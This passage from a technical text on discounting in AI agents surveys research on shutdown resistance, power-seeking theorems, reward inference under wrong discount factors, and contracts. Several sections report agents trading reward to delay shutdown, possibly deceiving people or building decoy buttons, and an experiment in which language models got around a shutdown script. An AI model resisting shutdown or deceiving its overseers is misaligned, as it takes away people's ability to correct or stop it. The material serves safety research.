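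A more patient agent will sacrifice more now for the same later gain. For a gain of 100 ten steps later, an agent with a constant discount factor γ will sacrifice up to about 35 now if γ = 0.9, and up to about 90 if γ = 0.99.

Thornley gives the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after one more step without any discoveries. Then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 50 facts at the first step to postpone its shutdown by one step. An agent with a constant discount factor would make this trade if the factor is above 0.495, and at 0.99 it would give up 99 facts for the same delay.

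The theorem suggests that patient agents are unlikely to be deterred from resisting shutdown just because it would take time and energy away from their work. However, the theorem covers only how much an agent would give up to influence the button, and an agent may never find a way to influence it without giving up more.

A less patient agent would sacrifice less to resist being shut down, but Thornley points out that it would also be less useful. An agent without even minimal patience would always choose whatever was best at the next step, and if steps were short, its behavior would seem aimless. He considers impatience a promising approach, which a later chapter covers, but only if people can ensure that tampering actually requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

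This trade-off applies only up to the principal's own discount factor. With an accurate model, an agent with γA equal to γP already follows the best policy by her measure. Making the agent more patient than that can't make it more useful to her, but it can still make it willing to give up more to avoid shutdown.

### Leaving some preferences incomplete

Thornley also mentions, as work in progress, training agents to violate Completeness, which would allow them to have a *preferential gap* between two options. An agent that is indifferent between a short run with five discoveries and a long run with three would prefer the long run if it had one more discovery, but an agent with a preferential gap could still prefer neither. If there is a gap between Continue and Stop, none of the three cases in the proof applies. The agent can still prefer Invest to Continue, so it can plan patiently within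 a run of a given length without valuing a longer run more.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, to train agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible for each length of game, and for making every available length equally likely. They came close to the best possible result on both measures.

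Thorstad objects that a longer game is sometimes worth having. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent often presses it because the longer game gives it time to collect both coins, while the trained agent plays each length half the time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the trained agent would collect about 50 on average. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax, and they have no upper limit.

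A principal who wants to be able to switch her agent off may accept the loss of coins, since the agent loses them only by not trying to prolong its own run. But in this example, the trained agent chooses at random whether to press the button, so it still postpones the end of the game half the time.

### Power and discount factors near 1

Thornley's theorem covers agents that want to be shut down as well as agents that don't. To predict which kind is more common, one has to say something about their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this by asking which actions are best under many different reward functions. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across these reward functions:

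power(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the value of the best policy from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Their theorems are about "most" reward functions in a special sense. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states support the claim as contradict it. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off for ever or in either of two other permanent states, and the three states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Being switched off is best in only two of the six possible orders.

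Turner and colleagues' results depend on the discount factor, γ. For every γ, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal and to give the agent more power, but this requires a strict symmetry. The futures available after that action must include a copy, with the states relabelled, of those available after the alternative. Turner and colleagues treat maximising average reward as the case γ = 1. Weaker conditions are enough there, and the best policies tend to avoid shutdown.

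Only the result about power extends to discount factors close to 1. If an action leads to strictly more power at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The theorems don't establish whether such an action is also optimal more often at those discount factors, and the paper's suggestion that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources is a conjecture. Saklakov cites the paper for the claim that almost all reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, which is stronger than what the theorems prove. In the example with three states, two thirds of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

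A small calculation shows how much γ can matter. Suppose an agent can switch itself off and receive the off state's reward for ever. Or it can stay on, pass through d states where it has no choice, and then settle permanently in the best of nine others. Draw the reward of every state at random between 0 and 1. The states on the way have an average reward of 0.5, the best of nine has an average of 0.9, and γ^d is the share of the total weight that falls after the journey. The probability that staying on is better is therefore

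0.5 × (1 − γ^d) + 0.9 × γ^d = 0.5 + 0.4γ^d

Patience changes which reward functions favour staying on mainly when the agent's options lie far in the future. If the journey to them takes one step, staying on is better for 86% of reward functions at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99, so a mismatch between these values hardly matters. If it takes 100 steps, the share is 50% at γ = 0.9, 65% at 0.99, 74% at 0.995 and 86% at 0.999.

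Lowering an agent's discount factor γ may change the kind of power it seeks without making it passive. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that greedier policies might accumulate short-term power and Blackwell-optimal ones long-term power. He proves part of this for γ = 0. If actions have deterministic outcomes and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the action that gains the most power leads to the state with the most possible next states. So a myopic agent has more power at a junction of five dead ends than on a single road to a city, while the reverse is true of a patient agent. Turner gives an example where one action gains more power at γ near 0 and another at γ near 1.

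His argument about resources is informal. An agent with $1,000,000 and two years can bring about many more outcomes than one with $1,000 and two months, so he speculates that agents with γ near 1 will tend to seek nearly all available resources. Such an agent would seek them to keep its options open, whereas the patient agent in the last chapter accumulated money to earn a return.

### Does counting reward functions predict behaviour?

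Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems give little support to the fear that artificial agents will take control from humanity. Power in Turner's sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it. To conclude that seeking power would lead to catastrophe, one would also have to show that the agent's goals make disempowering people worthwhile.

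He also shows that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With 20 states in Dreamland and nine outside, and rewards drawn at random as before, the best state is in Dreamland 69% of the time. If this were a real prediction, developers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. But a sensible agent might see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state either.

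Thorstad's third objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function, not a shuffled version of it, and that training doesn't assign rewards at random. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't more likely to harm her just because there are many ways to harm her.

This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, especially for a discount mismatch, where the agent has the principal's reward function and there are no reward functions to shuffle. A developer who knows the reward function can calculate whether avoiding shutdown increases total discounted reward at γA. But good values are less reassuring here than Thorstad suggests, because an agent that shares the principal's reward function can still have reason to avoid shutdown. The foundation's agent values the same grants as its principal, yet it would give up a quarter of the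 fund to keep control of it.

### Agents that people ask to stop

Thorstad's other paper challenges an earlier step in Thornley's argument. Thornley's First Theorem implies, under some further conditions, that an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply.

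The first reason disappears if the two parties differ only in patience. The head of the foundation wants the agent to stop because it spends too slowly for her. The agent already knows what the grants are worth and how the fund will grow, so her request gives it no new information about either. The second reason remains if the reward function gives enough weight to obeying her. That weight must be larger for a more patient agent.

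Thornley doubts that developers could train a reliable aversion to tampering. An agent punished for blocking the shutdown button might learn to avoid only that method, and mislead people or build a decoy button instead. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity. Thorstad answers that an agent needs such training only if it is otherwise willing to ignore urgent requests, which Thornley hasn't shown.

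Thorstad makes a similar point about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which does depend on patience. They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutting down no longer best, provided the discount factor γ is high enough. They then assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, which makes shutdown unlikely when there are many states the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad rejects this assumption because modern systems apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

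Experiments provide some evidence of resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

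Thorstad cites a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind in which three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. He concludes that the original experiment is weak evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high and the request is clear. It is even weaker evidence about patience, because the researchers didn't vary how much the models discounted later rewards, and a model with an unfinished list of problems has a reason to keep going even if it gives no weight to rewards beyond the next few minutes.

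## Inferring what the principal wants with the wrong discount factor

The agents in earlier chapters knew the principal's reward function. Many real agents have to estimate it from her choices, and a mistake about her discount factor then distorts the estimate. Suppose her discount factor is 0.8, and she can have something worth 4 to her now or something worth 10 in five steps. The later good is worth 10 × 0.8^5, or about 3.3, to her today, so she takes the 4. An observer who assumes that her discount factor is 0.95 concludes from the same choice that the later good is worth less than 4/0.95^5, or about 5.2, when it arrives.

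An agent that acts on this estimate will supply too little of the later good, even when she doesn't have to wait for it. If it could immediately give her either that good or something worth 6 to her, it would choose the latter, although she would prefer the good worth 10.

An observer who assumes a person is less patient than they are will overestimate how much they value delayed goods. A person with a discount factor of 0.95 would wait five steps for a good worth 6 instead of taking one worth 4 now. An observer who sees that choice and assumes a discount factor of 0.8 will conclude that the delayed good is worth more than 12.

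The error grows with the delay. If the principal is indifferent between an amount now and a good that arrives d steps later, the observer's estimate of the good's value equals its true value times (true factor/assumed factor)^d. The next table gives the estimate as a share of the true value.

| Delay (steps) | True factor 0.99, assumed 0.995 | True factor 0.995, assumed 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 105% |
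| 100 | 60% | 165% |
| 200 | 37% | 274% |
| 500 | 8% | 1,241% |

If the agent also plans with the factor the observer assumed, the two mistakes cancel as long as nothing changes. An agent that infers and plans with 0.95 would take the 4, just as she did. But suppose the later good arrives after one step and the alternative is worth 5. She would wait, because 0.8 × 10 is 8. The agent would take the 5, because it values the later good at 4.9 or less.

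### Potential shaping

Estimating a reward function from behaviour is *reward inference*, also known as inverse reinforcement learning. Its basic difficulty is that many reward functions produce the same behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described one large family of them in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′. This is *potential shaping*. The agent receives γΦ(s′) for entering a state and pays Φ(s′) for leaving it one step later. Discounting multiplies the later payment by γ, so the two cancel exactly. Over the whole future only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy loses this same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

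The cancellation works for only one discount factor. If the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent discounts with γ₂, each state the agent enters leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with three states, where an agent can go from the first to the last directly or through the middle one. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1 and the detour gives 0, and shaping then adds 995 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.995, the discounted penalty is 995, which cancels the added reward, so the agent still goes directly. At 0.99, the discounted penalty is only 990, so the detour has a total value of 5 and the agent takes it.

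An observer can't tell which of these two reward functions belongs to a person with a discount factor of 0.995, however long they watch her. Choosing the wrong one makes no difference if the agent also plans with 0.995, but it can completely change what the agent does if it plans with 0.99. A discount mismatch is therefore more dangerous when the agent has learned its reward function than when it was given the true one. The limits on the principal's loss in the earlier chapter assumed that the agent had her true rewards, so they don't cover an agent that pursues the reward of 995.

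### Inference with a wrong discount factor

Inferring rewards from behaviour requires a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. Three models are common. In the simplest, the person always acts optimally. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, she chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably she picks the best. With β = 1 and two actions worth 2 and 1, she takes the better one 73% of the time. In the third, she maximises reward plus a bonus for varying her behaviour. In all three, potential shaping with the discount factor the model assumes leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

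Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of how behaviour depends on reward, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor γ may infer a reward function whose optimal policies differ from those of the true one. This holds in any environment where some action affects which state comes next. The same problem can arise when the observer infers the rewards with the correct γ but someone then uses them with a different one.

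A mistake about β, which describes how erratic the principal is, is harmless by comparison. Doubling β has the same effect on her behaviour as doubling all her rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An observer can therefore be badly wrong about β and still learn what she prefers, whereas even a small error about her patience can lead to the wrong conclusion. If the observer knows that only a single transition carries any reward, an error about her patience can also be harmless, because such a problem has no switch points.

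Skalse and Abate raised the obvious objection themselves. Their test requires exactly the same optimal policies, so a reward function could fail it while being almost right. If the assumed discount factor is close to the true one, they wrote, the learned policies will "presumably" be similar to the right ones.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate check this by measuring the error as a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by shaping or scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the assumed and true discount factors differ only slightly, no error limit below 0.5 holds for every reward function, so in the worst case the estimate is no better than a reward function picked at random.

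The reply doesn't hold in every case, but it may still be right about typical ones, because the worst case requires more extreme rewards as the two factors get closer. In the three-state example, the factors differ by 0.005, so Φ must exceed 200 to reverse a choice worth 1. If they differed by 0.0005, Φ would have to exceed 2,000. The observer would have to infer a reward function with enormous rewards and penalties that almost cancel, and a method that prefers small or simple rewards would rarely choose one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single counterexample is enough to violate their definition of robustness, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. The observer would then need to be sure that the true reward function wasn't among those ruled out.

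### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier paper, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first confirm that in the worst case, when actions are continuous, an observer can get a person's rewards badly wrong even if her behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model. The example they construct is artificial, because it alters her behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

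They then add a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some reward makes an action less attractive to her, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward estimate is at most a constant times the divergence between her behaviour and the observer's model of it. If the only mistake is in the discount factor, that divergence is at most

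2 × |A| × Rmax × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax the largest reward. The last part of the formula is the difference between the two effective horizons, so the error should shrink steadily as the assumed horizon approaches the true one.

This limit is loose for long horizons. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and horizons of 100 and 200 steps, the limit is 400. A divergence of 1 is already large, since that is the divergence between a person who always takes some action and a model that gives that action a 37% chance.

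Hong and colleagues also tested the idea in three grid worlds. A simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer place with a reward of 1. The observer had to estimate the value of the goal and knew everything else except the discount factor, which it assumed to be higher than it was. The more short-sighted the person was, the more often she stopped early and the worse the estimate became. The error grew gradually.

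The two pairs of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data fit only one reward function, which rules out potential shaping. In the grid worlds only one number was unknown, so potential shaping could not arise there either. Skalse and Abate object that real data seldom fit only one reward function. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards, since a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite ways.

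An observer who already knows most of the principal's reward function, and only has to infer how much she values one good, can therefore expect a small error in γ to cause only a limited error in the estimate. If the observer has to learn the whole function from her behaviour, the resulting error may be large.

### Learning the discount factor as well

If so much depends on γ, the observer might try to learn it too. A single policy gives little information about γ, since it is optimal over a whole range of discount factors. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues give an example with four states and two actions, in which the optimal policy changes at two switch points, 0.38 and 0.91. An observer who sees the policy for the highest range learns only that γ is at least 0.91, so the horizon could be 11 steps or 11,000. If the person's policy may also fall short of the best possible value by up to 10%,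 it is consistent with any discount factor above 0.09.

The range narrows if the environment keeps changing and she adapts to it. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 in four problems with 10 to 100 states. They changed the rewards and transition probabilities over 20 stages, found the range of γ that fitted the agent's policy at each stage, and kept only the values that fitted at every stage. In two problems, both ends of the remaining range rounded to 0.90. In the other two, the ranges were 0.87 to 0.90 and 0.87 to 0.91, which leaves the horizon uncertain by a few steps.

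However, this method can find γ only if the observer already knows the rewards, the reverse of reward inference, which takes γ as given. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally at every stage and that its discount factor never changes. An observer who knows neither the rewards nor γ faces the problem in the opening example, where the person making the choice could be patient and care little for the later good, or impatient and care a lot about it.

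Varying the delay can separate the discount factor from the value of the good. The person in that example would give up as much as 10 to have the good immediately, but only 3.28 to have it in five steps. The ratio, 0.328, is γ^5, so γ is 0.8, and the first answer gives the value of the good. Researchers use such comparisons in questionnaires about money to measure people's patience, and have given similar questionnaires to language models. But the calculation assumes that she has a single discount factor.

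### People who discount hyperbolically

People who discount hyperbolically have no constant discount factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives her a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits a step after that give 30. She weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1+t). At home, she values joining and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once she is at the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

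What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

- A *resolute* person sticks to her first plan, so she joins and exercises.
- A *naive* person follows whatever plan looks best at the moment. She joins, then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees that she won't exercise, so she never joins.

Here, three people with the same rewards and the same discounting do three different things, though they would behave identically if their discount factor were constant. An observer who assumed a constant factor would naturally conclude that the naive person enjoys buying memberships and that the sophisticated one doesn't think fitness is worth the effort.

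Suppose an observer knows exactly how the principal discounts and which type she is, and has unlimited data on her behaviour. The observer wants to work out the best policy at some constant discount factor γ, perhaps to help her follow a consistent plan. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment with a fixed maximum length, each reward function has a counterpart that leads her to behave in the same way but has a different optimal policy at γ, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which policy is right.

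The proof makes an exception when γ equals her weight on a reward one step away, which is 1/(1+k) for a hyperbolic discounter. Even then, the inference fails in some environments, because her weights differ from the constant factor's at longer delays.

### Plans that change with time

Discount functions other than hyperbolic ones can cause the same trouble. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one, both in full. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward available rises from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An observer might conclude that it doesn't value the rewards. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at step 3.

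A principal's patience can also change with age without making her inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that she will never revise her plans if her weights on future dates stay in the same proportions to one another as she ages. Suppose she always gives date t a weight of 1/t². At date 10, she gives the next date 83% of the current date's weight, and at date 100 she gives it 98%. An observer who measured her discount factor only at date 10 would eventually treat her as far more impatient than she is.

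Small inconsistencies in how the principal discounts the future do little harm. Measured by her initial weights, her loss from changing her mind is at most the sum of the changes in her weights from each step to the next, plus a term for the distant future that can be made arbitrarily small. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore matter little. With large inconsistencies, her loss can almost reach this limit.

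Someone who knows that her preferences will change can treat her future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has an equilibrium, meaning a plan that none of her selves has a reason to abandon, but it can have several. The agent that kept waiting for a larger reward has two. In one it is ready to collect at every odd step and gets 1/2, and in the other it is ready at every even step and gets 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case where no single list of weights, constant factor or not, can explain the equilibrium behaviour. An observer who fits one discount curve to such a person will therefore misjudge her preferences, however flexible the curve is.

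### Groups with different discount factors

Groups run into the same problem even if every member is consistent. Suppose a foundation has two trustees with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.95, and it gives each future reward the average of their weights. Offered 6 now or 10 in five steps, the foundation takes the 6, because the later reward is worth only 5.5. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 2.1 and 2.5, so it plans to wait for the larger one. It switches to the smaller reward when that reward is two steps away.

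An observer who saw only the foundation's immediate choice would infer a discount factor below 0.903, while one who saw only its plan would infer a factor above 0.903. With many members whose discount rates follow an exponential distribution, the average of their discount functions is exactly hyperbolic, by the same arithmetic as for an unknown hazard rate.

The trustees could avoid these reversals by always counting delays from the foundation's first day. Lattimore and Hutter's result implies that the foundation would then never change its plans. But the impatient trustee's weights shrink faster, so the patient trustee would have 85% of the influence by step 10. If the trustees insisted on equal influence at every meeting, the reversals would return. An agent that serves them has to know which arrangement they want, and their past choices may not reveal it.

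### When it is safer to assume too much impatience

An observer who can't describe a person's discounting exactly can still choose which kind of error to make. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for an AI that nudges people towards distant goals, such as an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy instead of watching television. At each step, the AI can either remind her why the therapy matters, which makes her more patient for one step, or leave her alone. It therefore has to predict whether she would reach the goal unaided.

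The AI can make two kinds of error. It can miss a nudge that she needed, in which case she settles for the television, or it can send one that she didn't need, which annoys her. Moore and colleagues treat a missed nudge as the worse error. The simulated people discount hyperbolically, but planning with a hyperbolic model takes much more computation, so they looked for a constant factor that would never lead the AI to miss a needed nudge. Their answer is

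γ = 1/(1+k)

A hyperbolic discounter's weights fall fastest over the first step, to 1/(1+k) of their initial value. If the AI assumes a constant discount factor of 1/(1+k), it never overstates how much she values the later of two rewards relative to the earlier one. It therefore predicts that she will choose the distraction whenever she really would.

Suppose k is 1, the distraction is available immediately, and the goal, worth 1, is two steps away. The principal values the goal at 1/3. The AI assumes a constant discount factor of 0.5, so it infers that she values the goal at 0.25.

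| Value of the distraction | What she does unaided | AI that assumes 0.5 | AI that assumes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | reaches the goal | leaves her alone | leaves her alone |
| 0.3 | reaches the goal | nudges needlessly | leaves her alone |
| 0.4 | takes the distraction | nudges | misses the nudge |

An AI that assumes a discount factor of 0.7 estimates that the principal values the goal at 0.49, so it expects her to resist a distraction worth 0.4, but she doesn't. An older approximation sets the factor to e^(−k), or 0.37 here. An AI using this factor, like one using 0.5, never misses a needed nudge, but it sends unneeded ones when the distraction is worth between 0.14 and 0.33. With a factor of 0.5, that range is narrower, from 0.25 to 0.33.

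The proof assumes that the outcome of each action is certain, that effort along the way carries no penalty, and that the person always does what she values most. The AI must also believe that its nudges are as effective as possible, or it might stay silent because it expected a nudge to fail.

Moore and colleagues dropped most of these assumptions in their experiments. They generated 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states and ran each five times. The simulated people had values of k between 0.1 and 5, sometimes made mistakes, and received a penalty for every step. The AI had to learn how the environment worked over 100 episodes. It gained 1 when the person reached the goal, lost 1 when she took the distraction, and lost 0.1 for each nudge.

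An AI that used the constant factor 1/(1+k) did better than one that modelled the person's hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic model predicted her values more accurately, but its mistakes led it to miss more of the nudges she needed. These mistakes came from its imperfect knowledge of the environment, since it did as well as a fully informed AI when the researchers gave it the true transition probabilities. Raising the constant factor by 0.2, so that the AI assumed she was more patient, also led to more missed nudges and lower rewards.

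Too much caution reduced the total reward. An AI that nudged at every step never missed a needed nudge, but its rate of unneeded ones was 0.8, compared with about 0.075 for the AI that used e^(−k), and its total reward was low. The AI that used e^(−k) did worse than the one that used 1/(1+k), except with people who were already fairly patient. An AI that learned the discount factor from behaviour did worse than one with the fixed factor mainly when the goal was close. This gap shrank for more distant goals, so Moore and colleagues suggest starting from 1/(1+k) and adjusting it as data come in.

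Assuming too much impatience was safer here because a missed nudge could turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, which is 20 times the loss from a needless nudge. If each intervention carried a large penalty, or took a decision away from the person, assuming too little impatience could easily be safer. The AI also needs to know k, perhaps from a questionnaire, and an estimate that is too low would make it miss nudges again. All the people were simulated. They discounted hyperbolically but, unlike the gym-goer, didn't go back on their plans, so the experiments leave out one of the main ways real people fail to reach distant goals.

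Moore and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen constant discount factor would also work for reward inference. The factor that is cautious for nudging is not cautious for reward inference. A person with k = 1 who is indifferent between 1 now and some good in five steps values that good at 6. An observer who assumes her discount factor is 0.5 will conclude that she values it at 32, and an agent that acts on this estimate will sacrifice far too much to get it.

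## Contracts between parties who discount differently

In the earlier chapters, the agent wanted what the principal wanted but timed it badly, so a difference in patience could only hurt her. When each side wants things for itself, as an employer and a worker do, both can gain from the difference. Suppose a principal with discount factor γP = 0.96 and an agent with γA = 0.98 own a machine that produces one indivisible prize per step. If they take turns, each gets about half of what all the prizes would be worth to them. If the principal takes the first 24 prizes and the agent takes all the later ones, each gets about 62%, because the first 24 steps hold 62% of the principal's total discounted weight but only 38% of the agent's.

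With equal discount factors this trade would gain them nothing, because any share of the value that one side gave up would be exactly the share the other received. (As Kochov and Song (2020) show in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, even two people with identical preferences may gain from trading over time if those preferences are not a simple discounted sum.)

### An equal split that does not stay equal

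Suppose the principal and the agent sign an agreement that maximises the sum of their values, each calculated at its own discount factor. The agreement then weights a unit of utility at step t by γP^t for the principal and γA^t for the agent. These multipliers, called Pareto weights, start out equal, but with discount factors of 0.96 for the principal and 0.98 for the agent, the agent has 67% of the total weight after 34 steps, 89% after 100 and 98% after 200. With logarithmic utility, they divide each step's income in proportion to their weights, so an agreement that splits income equally today leaves the principal with 11% of it at step 100. The patient owner's share of capital grew in the same way.

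She agreed to this because she hardly cared about step 100 when she signed. Once step 100 arrives, she cares about it a great deal and would like to start again from equal weights.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that two players with different discount factors can usually reach combinations of payoffs that no mixture of single-round outcomes provides. But many of the plans that produce these payoffs can't be equilibria, however patient the players are, even if each player gets more from the whole plan than he could secure alone. In the prize example, the principal gets nothing after the first 24 steps. If she could get anything by walking away, she would do so at step 25, and an agent that foresaw this would not let her have the first 24 prizes. Making both sides more patient only delays the point at which she wants to leave.

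Fujishige and Chen (2013) proved that the possible gains usually grow as the horizon gets longer. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, corrected Lehrer and Pauzner's claim that it makes no difference whether the players can use lotteries. If prizes are indivisible and the players can't use lotteries, a tiny increase in what the patient side demands can cause a sudden drop in the most that the impatient side can get.

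People find the trade when it is easy to keep. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, had 204 participants play a repeated game in pairs. If the two players coordinated, one received 6 points and the other 1, and if they failed, both received nothing. Each player had a fixed chance of staying in the game after every round, which served as their discount factor, and the pair could chat before they started. With factors of 0.3 and 0.9, the plan with the highest total value gives the impatient player the 6 points for two rounds and the patient player the 6 points in every later round. In nearly all games the pairs did this or switched one round later. With factors of 0.3 and 0.4, most pairs alternated, but the less patient player nearly always got the 6 points first, and fewer pairs failed to coordinate than when both factors were 0.3. However, the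 impatient player had no reason to break the deal, because refusing to cooperate after the switch would have meant 0 points instead of 1. Lehrer and Pauzner's difficulty arises when a player would get more from walking away than in this game.

### Why late pay works, and what it wastes

A principal usually has a second reason to care about when she pays, because she can't see everything the agent does. Suppose a job lasts ten steps, and at any step the agent could gain 5 by cheating, which would end the job before the agent was paid for that step. If the principal pays the same amount at every step, she has to pay 5 each time, or 50 in all, because at the last step the agent has only that step's pay to lose. If she instead makes one large payment at the end, the prospect of losing it deters cheating at all ten steps.

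If both discount factors are 0.98, a single final payment of 6.00 is worth 5 to the agent at the first step and more later, so the agent never cheats. The payment costs the principal 5 in today's terms, which is the least that could deter cheating at the first step.

Now let γA be 0.96 while γP stays at 0.98. If she promises the agent x for tomorrow, the promise costs her γP·x today, but it is worth only γA·x to the agent, so she can reduce today's pay by no more than that. Each such promise wastes

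(γP − γA)x

To deter cheating, the principal must always owe the agent at least 5, so each promise for the next step wastes 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. The cheapest scheme pays 0.20 at each of the first nine steps and 5 at the last, and costs her 5.83 instead of 5. A single final payment would now cost 6.02. So she still delays most of the pay, but no longer all of it.

### Distortions that return after every good year

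*Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting* (Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral, 2020) analyzes how this waste affects a contract when the agent knows something the principal doesn't. A supplier, the principal, provides capital each period to a small firm, the agent. The firm's productivity is high or low, and only the firm can see which. The supplier can commit to a long-term contract, but the firm can leave whenever the rest of the contract has negative value to it.

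In a single period, a highly productive firm is tempted to report low productivity to get the cheaper terms meant for a struggling firm. To make it report honestly, the supplier has to leave it some extra profit, called an *information rent*. The more capital a low-productivity firm receives, the more tempting it is to pose as one and the larger this rent must be. To reduce this rent, the supplier gives a firm that reports low productivity less capital than would be efficient, and this shortfall is the distortion.

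When the relationship lasts many periods and both sides are equally patient, the supplier can promise the firm future rents and charge it their full value today, so keeping the promises costs the supplier nothing overall. The first time the firm reports high productivity, the distortion disappears for good.

If the firm is less patient, it will pay only γA·x today for a rent that costs the supplier γP·x. Every future rent is now expensive, so the supplier never stops holding rents down by undersupplying low-productivity firms. Write d for the distortion, αH for the probability that high productivity follows high, and αL for the probability that it follows low. From one low report to the next, the distortion changes by the rule

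next d = b·d + aL

where b = (γA/γP)(αH − αL)/(1 − αL) and aL = (1 − γA/γP)·αL/(1 − αL). A firm that has never reported high productivity starts from the one-period distortion, αL/(1 − αH). After a high report, the next low report starts the sequence again from aH = (1 − γA/γP)·αH/(1 − αH). When the discount factors are equal, aL and aH are both zero.

In this example, γP is 0.98 and γA is 0.96. A firm's productivity is either 1 or 1.5, and it stays the same from one period to the next 80% of the time. With k units of capital, a firm produces 2√k times its productivity. The efficient supply for a low-productivity firm is then 1 unit. The table shows how much capital such a firm gets.

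| Low reports in a row | Never high before, equal patience | Never high before, less patient firm | After a high report, equal patience | After a high report, less patient firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |

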